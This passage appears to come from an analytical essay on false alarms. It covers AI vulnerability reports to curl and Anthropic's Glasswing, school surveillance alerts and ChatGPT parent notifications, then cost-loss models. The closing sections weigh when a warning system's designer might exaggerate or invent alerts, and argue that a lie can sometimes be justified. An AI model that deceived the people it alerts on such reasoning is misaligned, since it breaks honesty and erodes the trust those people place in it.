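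Better AI and the end of the bounty could both have contributed. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Changes to curl's bounty can't explain the trend in those projects, so better AI was probably an important cause. The bounty's role is less clear. Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted the bad reports, but other open-source projects that paid bounties had not seen a similar surge.

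The maintainers' workload grew even though the reports were as accurate as they had been before the slop. Stenberg's *The pressure*, from May 2026, says that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. True reports also take more work than false ones, because someone has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Curl used to confirm about 12 vulnerabilities a year. In 2026, it had confirmed 81 by November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Other projects may be under similar pressure, since researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale, according to Evans's *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026).

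Curl then accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, apart from those covered by paid support contracts, so that maintainers could rest. Since October 26, it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the volume of reports was the only reason for this change, and acknowledged that it would give attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws.

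The maintainers still acted quickly on a serious warning. On September 15, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg writes that the team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle by two weeks. The report fully demonstrated the attack, so the team did not have to take the warning on trust. This is only one case, but it suggests that years of bad reports had not made the team slow to respond to a serious one.

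### Forty-five warnings in one email

The Anthropic researcher had used OSS Scanner, which the company now offers to open-source projects. Curl had ended its bounty partly because of AI warnings, but it signed up for the scanner in late October, a sign of some confidence in them.

On November 5, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg gives the team's initial verdicts:

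| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Whether this is a good record depends on what the reports are supposed to find. Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. Most of the others resemble nuisance alerts, since they needed no urgent security response. The 11% is also partly because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought they labeled far too many issues as vulnerabilities. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

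Security analysts who monitor company networks for intrusions describe a similar problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found in *99% False Positives* that many of the alarms these analysts called false had correctly detected unusual activity that turned out to be legitimate.

Calling a finding "confirmed" doesn't help if the recipient applies a different standard. In May, a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After hours of checking, the curl team accepted one. Three others were behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, also reviewed curl and reported 22 issues. As of Stenberg's email of June 12, 2026, the team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

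### Anthropic's ledger of unfixed flaws

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The work is part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and also gives selected organizations access to Mythos. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
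| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, or about 12% using Anthropic's figure of 629.

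The lower figure, 217, probably understates the number of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are part of the 629, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, emphasized that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, but Anthropic's broader count rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The 421 comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), a VulnCheck post that criticized the mismatch between the two counts.

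The share of patched flaws has also grown. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%), according to figures quoted in a post on the security site Openwall (2026). Still, most reported flaws remain unpatched, which Schneier (2026) called "weird" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*.

### Doubt or lack of time

An unpatched flaw doesn't necessarily mean that a maintainer doubted or ignored a warning, because the maintainer may not have received one. Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many of the findings that the outside firms confirmed, because it lacks the capacity.

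Of the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody had patched, at least 3,006 had received a reply. The public totals don't show whether those replies accepted the finding, rejected it or asked for more time, so we can't tell from them how much of the backlog is due to doubt.

Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The gap could be wider for the other findings if maintainers tend to publish ratings for the flaws they take most seriously. The gap doesn't show that Claude exaggerated deliberately, and Garrity suspects that it had poor instructions for judging severity. But a maintainer who expects inflated ratings has less reason to hurry when a report is rated critical.

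Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were true positives, but this figure does not measure how many findings maintainers would act on. It includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Most of the reports sent to maintainers had no outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

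The evidence that maintainers lack time is more direct. Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of the scanner's 45 reports described real problems, but 11 of those problems were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed curl's example and paused its security work from September 17 to October 6. No emergency arose during the break. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and needed a rest.

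Many of the reports are also recent, and VulnCheck's counts suggest that maintainers received more than half after early September. But that can't explain the whole backlog. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, most of the flaws reported by then would probably still be unpatched more than five months later.

Lack of time therefore seems to be a major cause, although doubt probably affects which reports maintainers leave until last. Leaving a minor flaw for later is often a reasonable risk. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it had identified as Anthropic's discoveries.

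Checking reports before sending them may help. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and verifies each one before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. That is about eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of findings per project doesn't obviously explain the difference. But KIberblick is describing its own work, and it may have chosen projects with more responsive maintainers.

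Checking also determines who bears the burden of false alarms. Anthropic pays when it hires a firm to review a finding, but if it sends the finding directly, the maintainers spend their own time discovering that it is wrong. Some maintainers have asked for unchecked reports, and curl can leave the program if the reports aren't worth the effort.

### A snack bag mistaken for a gun

When an AI system wrongly flags a student at school, the student has no such choice. School staff receive the warning, but if it is false, much of the harm falls on the student.

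On October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside after football practice with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which scans security camera footage for guns, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. The district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no gun and canceled it. The principal didn't notice the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

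Omnilert said afterward that its process had worked as intended, because it had sent the image to people for rapid review. The district's superintendent also defended the system, while local politicians called for a review of how schools used it. The student said he now waited inside after practice because he didn't feel safe outside.

The reviewers caught the software's mistake, but the harm occurred because the principal received the first message and missed the second. Sending alerts only to the reviewers until they confirm a weapon would prevent this failure but delay the response to a real gun.

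The principal's response was the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. For a principal, missing a gun is much worse than calling the police unnecessarily, so acting on even a doubtful alert can seem sensible. That judgment changes if the principal also considers the danger armed officers pose to a student. Since guns are rare on school grounds, a detector that monitors cameras all day could lead police to confront many unarmed students for each gun it finds, unless people filter out its errors.

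### Software that reads students' writing

Schools also use software to look for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers in what students write. One product, Gaggle, scans students' school accounts and alerts staff. An Associated Press investigation in August 2025 used public records to check Gaggle's performance in Lawrence, Kansas. The software had flagged almost 1,200 incidents over ten months, and school officials judged nearly two-thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 of these were false alarms about homework.

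That is a lower false alarm ratio than most sepsis alerts have, but these false alarms burden students as well as staff. Staff spend time on each alert, and students may have to explain private writing or schoolwork to an administrator. In Lawrence, officials called in photography students because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as possible nudity. The software had already removed the images from their accounts, and the students had to use their own copies to show that the flags were wrong.

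The consequences can be much worse when schools involve the police. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old in Tennessee who, in an online chat, made an offensive joke about killing people. Her school's monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her. She spent a night in jail. The software had correctly detected threatening words, so this was not simply a detection error. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school should have used the incident to teach her.

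The Lawrence district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. That may have made the alerts more useful to staff, but it didn't settle students' objections, which were only partly about accuracy. Current and former students sued the district in August 2025 over the monitoring itself.

### Alerts from a chatbot to parents

OpenAI added a similar channel to ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's systems detect possible signs of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and the company may then notify the parents. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but said this was better than staying silent. It gave no estimate in its announcement of how often false alarms would occur.

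The cost-loss rule supports a low threshold here if an alert leads to a calm conversation, since the alert could save a child's life. But depending on the family, a false alert could frighten parents, start a conflict or reveal something the teenager wasn't ready to share. The teenager might then stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that doesn't alert parents, and a later danger could go undetected. Measuring only how parents respond to alerts would miss this effect.

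## What rate of error or deception a warning channel can sustain

People keep responding to some warnings that are nearly always wrong and ignore others that are usually right. The table lists nine warning channels, starting with the one that had the smallest share of false or unneeded warnings.

| Channel | False or unneeded warnings | Observed response | Independent evidence | Feedback | Cost of responding |
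|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to pay 75 tokens, in the game run by Bolton and Katok | about 12% | Students followed 62% of it | None | After every round | Three-quarters of the possible loss |
| Conflict alerts studied by Wickens and colleagues | 45% | No slower at centers with more false alerts | Radar picture | Within minutes | A radio call |
| US tornado warnings | about 71% | Studies disagree; probably a small fall or none | Sky, television, neighbors | Rare and incomplete | Usually minutes in shelter |
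| TREWS sepsis alerts | about 75% | Clinicians evaluated 89% | Patient's chart and tests | Hours or days later | A short review |
| Monitor alarms at a children's hospital | 87% to 99.5% | Slower after many alarms in one study but not in a larger one | Knowledge of the child | At the bedside | A walk to the room |
| Plant alarm tested by Manzey and colleagues, no check | 90% | Students obeyed about 16% | None | During practice | One click |
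| The same alarm with a check | 90% | Students checked most alarms | An accurate image | From each check | About eight seconds |
| Reports to curl, early 2025 | 95% were not vulnerabilities | Maintainers kept checking but later ended rewards | The code | After checking | Often hours of work |
| Dam siren in Carnation | 8 of 8 | Few people seem to evacuate | Almost none | The same day | Leaving town |

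The share of warnings that were false was a poor predictor of how people responded. Students in Bolton and Katok's study often ignored advice that was usually right, while air traffic controllers kept responding to true alerts even where false ones were most common. The students had no other evidence, and following the advice cost them three-quarters of what they stood to lose. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar and only had to make a radio call to respond.

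The chemical plant experiments allow the closest comparison because both used the same detector with the same share of false alarms. Students ignored most alarms when they could not check them, but checked most of them when they could.

The error rate a warning channel can sustain also depends on what people learn after an alarm. Collienne Becker learned that Carnation's first alarm was probably false when a passing driver told her about a Facebook post, and a sheriff soon confirmed it, according to Nautilus. A family that shelters from a tornado may never learn whether one touched down across the county. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce later responses if the public understands why it happened, but that this doesn't hold for repeated false alarms.

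A channel can also fail because someone turns it off, so the rate of false alarms it can sustain may depend on how many that person will tolerate. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The rig's general alarm was off because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., and this may have added to the deaths.

No single percentage can account for all these differences. The often-cited threshold of 70% to 75% reliability is an estimate of when an aid stops improving performance, not of when people stop responding to it.

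### The limit for someone who weighs costs

Under the cost-loss rule, obeying warnings is worthwhile for a person as long as the share that are true, *v*, is at least that person's cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*. The false alarm ratio can therefore be as high as 1 − *C*/*L*, a limit that differs from person to person.

The limit is 90% with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, 99% with a ratio of 0.01, and only 25% with a ratio of 0.75, as in the more expensive version of Bolton and Katok's game. The students who played that version still should have followed every recommendation, because only about 12% were wrong. The villagers in Aesop's fable had a limit of 90%, but Roulston and Smith estimate that they stopped responding at about 67%.

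A forecaster who warns whenever the chance of danger reaches 10% will usually have a false alarm ratio well below the 90% limit. If the forecasts are accurate and their probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the warnings will cover probabilities from 10% to 100%. These average 55%, so 45% of the warnings will be false. The ratio reaches 90% only if nearly all of the warnings come when the chance is close to 10%.

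The limit also differs among people who receive the same warning. A family with a basement can shelter from a tornado more easily than a family that has to leave a mobile home. If people's cost-loss ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 30% of warnings were true, complying would make sense for 30% of people. The overall response would look like probability matching, even though each person would obey either every warning or none. A low compliance rate doesn't prove that people are behaving irrationally.

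An inexpensive way to check warnings raises the limit. Suppose a check costs *K* and always gives the right answer. Checking every warning and acting only on the true ones costs *K* + *vC* per warning on average, while ignoring them all costs *vL*. Checking costs less than ignoring when *v* is greater than *K*/(*L* − *C*).

In the experiment by Ugarov and colleagues, protection cost $5 and the possible loss was $20, so warnings were worth obeying without a check as long as fewer than 75% were false. If a perfect check were available for 50 cents, warnings would be worth checking until about 97% were false. Obeying without checking would be cheaper only if more than 90% of warnings were true.

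This could explain why Manzey's students checked most alarms in every group except the one where 90% were true. It also helps explain why controllers and curl's maintainers put up with so many false warnings. But any harm from the delay also counts against checking, and that harm could be severe if a dam has failed.

These limits assume people care only about their average outcome. Someone who especially fears a large loss has reason to comply even when warnings are false more often than the limits allow. The limits also assume people know how often warnings are true, which residents of tornado-prone counties mostly don't.

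### When false alarms reduce compliance

The cost-loss rule describes what people should do, but a forecaster also has to consider what they will do. Roulston and Smith modeled this by assuming that people comply more when the forecaster uses a higher threshold for issuing warnings. If *t* is the threshold and *q* is the share of warnings people obey, their assumption is:

*q* = *t*^*λ*

The number *λ* measures how strongly people react to false alarms. If it is zero, they obey every warning. If it is 1, a threshold of 60% produces 60% compliance. Larger values mean less compliance at every threshold below 100%.

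To find the best threshold, suppose again that the forecasts are accurate and their probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Count the possible loss as 1 and the cost of precautions as *c*, the cost-loss ratio. Without any precautions, the average loss is ½. With warnings, the average cost is:

½ + *qc*(1 − *t*) − ½*q*(1 − *t*²)

The middle term is the cost of precautions, because the forecaster warns on a share 1 − *t* of occasions and people act on a share *q* of those warnings. The last term is the loss they avoid. If *q* never changes, the total cost is lowest when *t* equals *c*, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule.

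Now suppose that *λ* is 1, so *q* equals *t*, and that the cost of precautions, *c*, is close to zero. The average cost becomes ½ − ½(*t* − *t*³). It is lowest when *t* − *t*³ is highest, which happens when 1 − 3*t*² = 0. The best threshold is therefore 1/√3, or about 58%.

With that threshold, the chance of danger behind each warning ranges from 58% to 100% and averages about 79%, so about 21% of warnings are false. The best threshold is similar even when precautions aren't almost free. At the villagers' cost-loss ratio of 0.1, it is 59%. Using it would reduce their average costs by about 28% compared with warning at a 10% chance of danger, because so few of them would obey warnings issued at the lower threshold.

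The forecaster can't solve the problem by raising the threshold much further, because more dangers would then arrive without a warning, even though people would obey a larger share of the warnings issued. For other values of *λ*, again with very cheap precautions, the same derivation gives a best threshold of the square root of *λ*/(*λ* + 2). The table shows the results.

| *λ* | Best threshold | False alarm ratio | Compliance | Share of losses prevented |
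|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 35% | 79% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 28% | 67% | 53% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 11% | 46% | 19% |

The best false alarm ratio ranges from 50% to 11%, depending entirely on *λ*. But Roulston and Smith assumed this compliance curve rather than measuring it. They describe the real relationship as poorly understood and note that people may also copy their neighbors or react mainly to recent false alarms.

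Bolton and Katok's game allows a rough test because its chances of loss were apparently spread evenly and each recommendation followed a fixed threshold. When protection cost 25 tokens, the computer recommended it once the chance of loss reached 25%, and students complied 87% of the time. When protection cost 75 tokens, the threshold was 75%, and they complied only 62% of the time. Fitting the curve to each result gives a *λ* of about 0.1 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. With cheap precautions, those values imply best thresholds of about 22% and 67%.

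Compliance was also lower at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the curve assumes. This is probably due to the price of protection and to what students would have done anyway, since 70% paid the lower price without any forecast. A realistic compliance curve would have to include the cost of responding, so an agency can't apply a *λ* measured for one kind of warning to another kind.

Roulston and Smith point out that 58% is close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. A cry-wolf effect could therefore justify a threshold that looks too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule. But this argument weakened when they extended the model to reflect that severe weather is rare and most forecasts give it a low probability. In the extended model, a 60% threshold made sense only if people were very intolerant of false alarms, with *λ* perhaps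 above 3. Even then, using it instead of the ordinary threshold reduced costs by less than 5%, because highly confident forecasts were uncommon.

### How trust changes over time

Roulston and Smith's compliance curve doesn't change, so their model can't show how a run of false alarms affects people's response to the next real danger. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates this for floods over 1,000 years. In the main version, trust runs from 0 to 1, rising by 0.1 after a correct warning and falling by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. A community's preparedness depends equally on trust and on its memory of past floods, which halves in about 25 years.

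In simulations by Sawada and colleagues, very low warning thresholds increased flood losses even when precautions cost nothing. In one simulation, a series of false alarms lowered trust, so a severe flood about a decade later did more damage even though the warning was correct. The researchers call this later damage an "implicit cost" of false alarms. The choice of threshold mattered more where high levees made floods rare, because those communities had fewer floods to remember and fewer correct warnings to restore their trust.

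The false alarm ratio that this model can sustain follows almost directly from the numbers the researchers chose. Leaving missed floods aside, trust falls if false alarms remove more of it than correct warnings add. When a false alarm removes 0.1 and a correct warning adds 0.1, that happens once more than half of the warnings are false. In another version, a false alarm removed 0.8, so it took eight correct warnings to offset it, which lowers the limit to about 11%.

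About 71% of US tornado warnings are false, yet many people still act on them. For trust to hold steady at that level in this model, each correct warning would have to add about two and a half times as much trust as a false alarm removes. One deadly tornado may impress people more than several false alarms do, but nobody has measured this ratio. Residents may also fail to notice many false alarms, in which case trust would fall more slowly than the model predicts.

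Misses can also damage trust. When Sawada and colleagues assumed that a missed flood reduced trust much more than a false alarm did, the best threshold for issuing a warning was lower. An agency that raises its threshold to protect its credibility could lose credibility if people care more about the disasters it misses than about its false alarms.

### How much deception compliance can absorb

Deliberately false alerts use up the same tolerance as honest errors. Suppose a share *d* of all alerts is invented and none of those alerts happens to coincide with a real danger. If a share *v* of the honest alerts is true, the share of all alerts that is true falls to *v*(1 − *d*). Someone who weighs costs should comply as long as this is at least *C*/*L*, which means:

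*d* ≤ 1 − (*C*/*L*)/*v*

The table gives the limit for a cost-loss ratio of 0.1.

| Honest alerts that are true | Maximum share of alerts that can be invented | Invented alerts per 100 honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 400 |
| 25% | 60% | 150 |
| 12% | 17% | 20 |
| 10% | 0% | 0 |

The 12% row matches the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Adding 20 invented alerts to 100 honest ones would make 12 of the 120 true, or exactly 10%, which is the break-even point at a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Counted hour by hour, only about 4% of the second version's alerts were true. At the same ratio, those alerts are already too unreliable to act on without other evidence, so the second version could not sustain any deception.

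Even a very accurate channel shouldn't deceive people right up to the point where they would stop complying. Suppose obeying an alert costs $10 and the danger would cost $100. If a channel sends 100 honest alerts and half of them are true, people who obey them all spend $1,000 and avoid $5,000 in losses. Adding 400 invented alerts raises their spending to $5,000, which cancels the $4,000 they gained from the honest alerts. They still have no reason to stop complying, even though the channel no longer benefits them.

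The calculation also assumes that people know how many alerts are invented but can't tell which ones. If they don't know how many, they may keep obeying even when the share of invented alerts is well above the limit, and lose money as a result. High compliance would then be evidence that the deception works, but not that the channel helps them.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that can order an evacuation even when its detector shows no threat. In one example, the authority orders an evacuation whenever the detector signals danger and sometimes when it doesn't, and it can't get full compliance. A good enough detector makes full compliance possible. This supports the idea that an inaccurate system has the least room for deception, although its designer may be most tempted to exaggerate when people already ignore the system's alerts.

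Another model, from *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, suggests that an agency with a strong reputation can benefit from some exaggeration. The agency has private information about a series of threats and decides what to tell someone who must prepare for them. It wants a good response now but also wants people to believe its later warnings. Its best policy is to downplay threats when its reputation is low, tell the truth when its reputation is moderate, and sometimes exaggerate when its reputation is high.

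That result gives only limited support for lying. "Reputation" in this model means how accurate people believe the agency's information is, so it leaves out the separate loss of trust when people learn that the agency misled them on purpose. Experiments by Kim, Schweitzer and their colleagues suggest that this loss can be large and slow to repair.

### The cost of being found out

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can include the risk of exposure. Suppose ten people each face a 10% chance of harm, which they can avoid by leaving a building. An honest warning would persuade six to leave, and an exaggerated one would persuade eight. The exaggeration therefore prevents an additional 0.2 harms on average, because two more people avoid a 10% chance of harm.

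Suppose there is a 1% chance that people discover the lie, and that discovery would reduce compliance with later alerts from 70% to 50%. If obeying a true alert always prevents one harm, discovery would cause 0.2 extra harms per later true alert. At a 1% chance of discovery, the lie's expected harm is 0.002 per later true alert. This expected harm equals the harm the lie prevents if 100 true alerts follow, and exceeds it if more follow.

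In general, the break-even number is the harm prevented by the lie, divided by the chance of exposure times the fall in compliance. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption changed | True alerts needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The chance of exposure is 10% | 10 |
| Compliance falls only to 60% | 200 |
| Obeying a true alert prevents harm one time in 20 | 2,000 |

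The last row is probably closer to hospital alerts, because staff often notice a sick patient without an alert and treatment doesn't always work. The Boston hospitals had 650 correctly flagged patients in one study, so a similar group of hospitals could reach 2,000 after treating about three times as many patients. Only alerts that arrive before trust recovers should count toward the total.

Little evidence is available for choosing these numbers. The 20-point fall in compliance matches the gap between honest partners and well-meaning liars in Levine and Schweitzer's experiment. But those participants played for small sums, and nobody has measured the equivalent fall for nurses or residents. The chance of exposure is even harder to estimate, because successful deceptions leave no public record.

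The calculation also covers only one lie. If a designer tells 100 such lies and each has an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 63%. If all the lies work and compliance still falls by only 20 points, the break-even number rises to about 158 true alerts, which seems to favor frequent lying because the designer benefits from all 100 lies but loses compliance only once. The drop would probably be larger, because people would react more strongly to uncovering a hundred lies than to uncovering one. If compliance fell by 50 points, the break-even number would be about 63.

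### A small audience

The calculation favors lying most when few alerts remain. Suppose a home monitor serves one patient and will give ten more true alerts before the patient stops using it. With the original numbers, the lie prevents 0.2 harms and is expected to cause only 0.02.

A small audience doesn't always make exposure unlikely. Carnation is a small town, but its residents soon learned that the siren was false. If someone had set off that siren deliberately and discovery were certain, the harm from the same lie would equal its benefit after only one later true alert.

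An AI system's warnings may also reach more people than they seem to, because the rule that produced one exaggerated alert could be running in hundreds of hospitals. If each of the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model had only ten true alerts still to come, discovering an exaggeration that reduced trust at all of them would affect 7,310 true alerts.

### An emergency

A lie can do more good in an emergency. If the building held 100 people instead of ten, the same exaggeration would prevent two harms on average, and the break-even number of true alerts would rise from 100 to 1,000. A channel that people seldom need might never send that many.

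But a large evacuation attracts more scrutiny. When the danger has a 10% chance, nothing happens nine times in ten, and people may demand an explanation. If an inquiry raised the chance of exposure from 1% to 20%, the break-even number would fall to 50.

The benefit of deception also has to be measured against the best honest warning rather than against no warning. When danger is very likely, an honest warning may persuade almost everyone, so a lie would add little. Exaggeration can change more people's decisions when danger is unlikely, but those warnings are also the most likely to prove false. Telling people honestly that the risk is small but still justifies leaving might achieve much of the same effect, without the risk of being caught in a lie.

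If there is no time to explain and only a lie will move people out of danger, lying can still be the better choice. That would justify a lie in that situation but not a general policy of exaggerating alerts, because a designer who writes a policy in advance has time to prepare an honest message.

### Prior consent

Prior consent can prevent much of the harm done when a deception is exposed. Airport screeners know that some of the guns on their screens are fictional, so learning that a particular gun was fictional doesn't reveal a broken promise. If exposure doesn't reduce compliance, the break-even number becomes infinite, and the designer no longer has to weigh the lie against its effect on future alerts.

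The limit on invented alerts still applies when people know about them, because they should allow for the inventions when deciding how to respond. For example, nurses might agree that a tenth of sepsis alerts will be tests. If 12% of the honest alerts are true, then 10.8% of all alerts will be true, which is just enough to justify a precaution with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. If a fifth are tests, the share falls to 9.6%, and the precaution is no longer worthwhile.

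This limit matters less if people learn that an alert is a test before they take the costly step, as airport screeners do.

To consent meaningfully to deception, people would need to be able to refuse and to be told how often to expect invented alerts, when they would learn the truth, and what an alert could lead them to do in the meantime. Telling them that deception is possible, as Liu and colleagues told some of their drivers, is not enough.

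Consent helps least with exaggerated warnings, the kind of deception a designer might most want to use. A patient who agreed in advance to let a doctor exaggerate a risk would have reason to discount the next frightening number, even if it was accurate.
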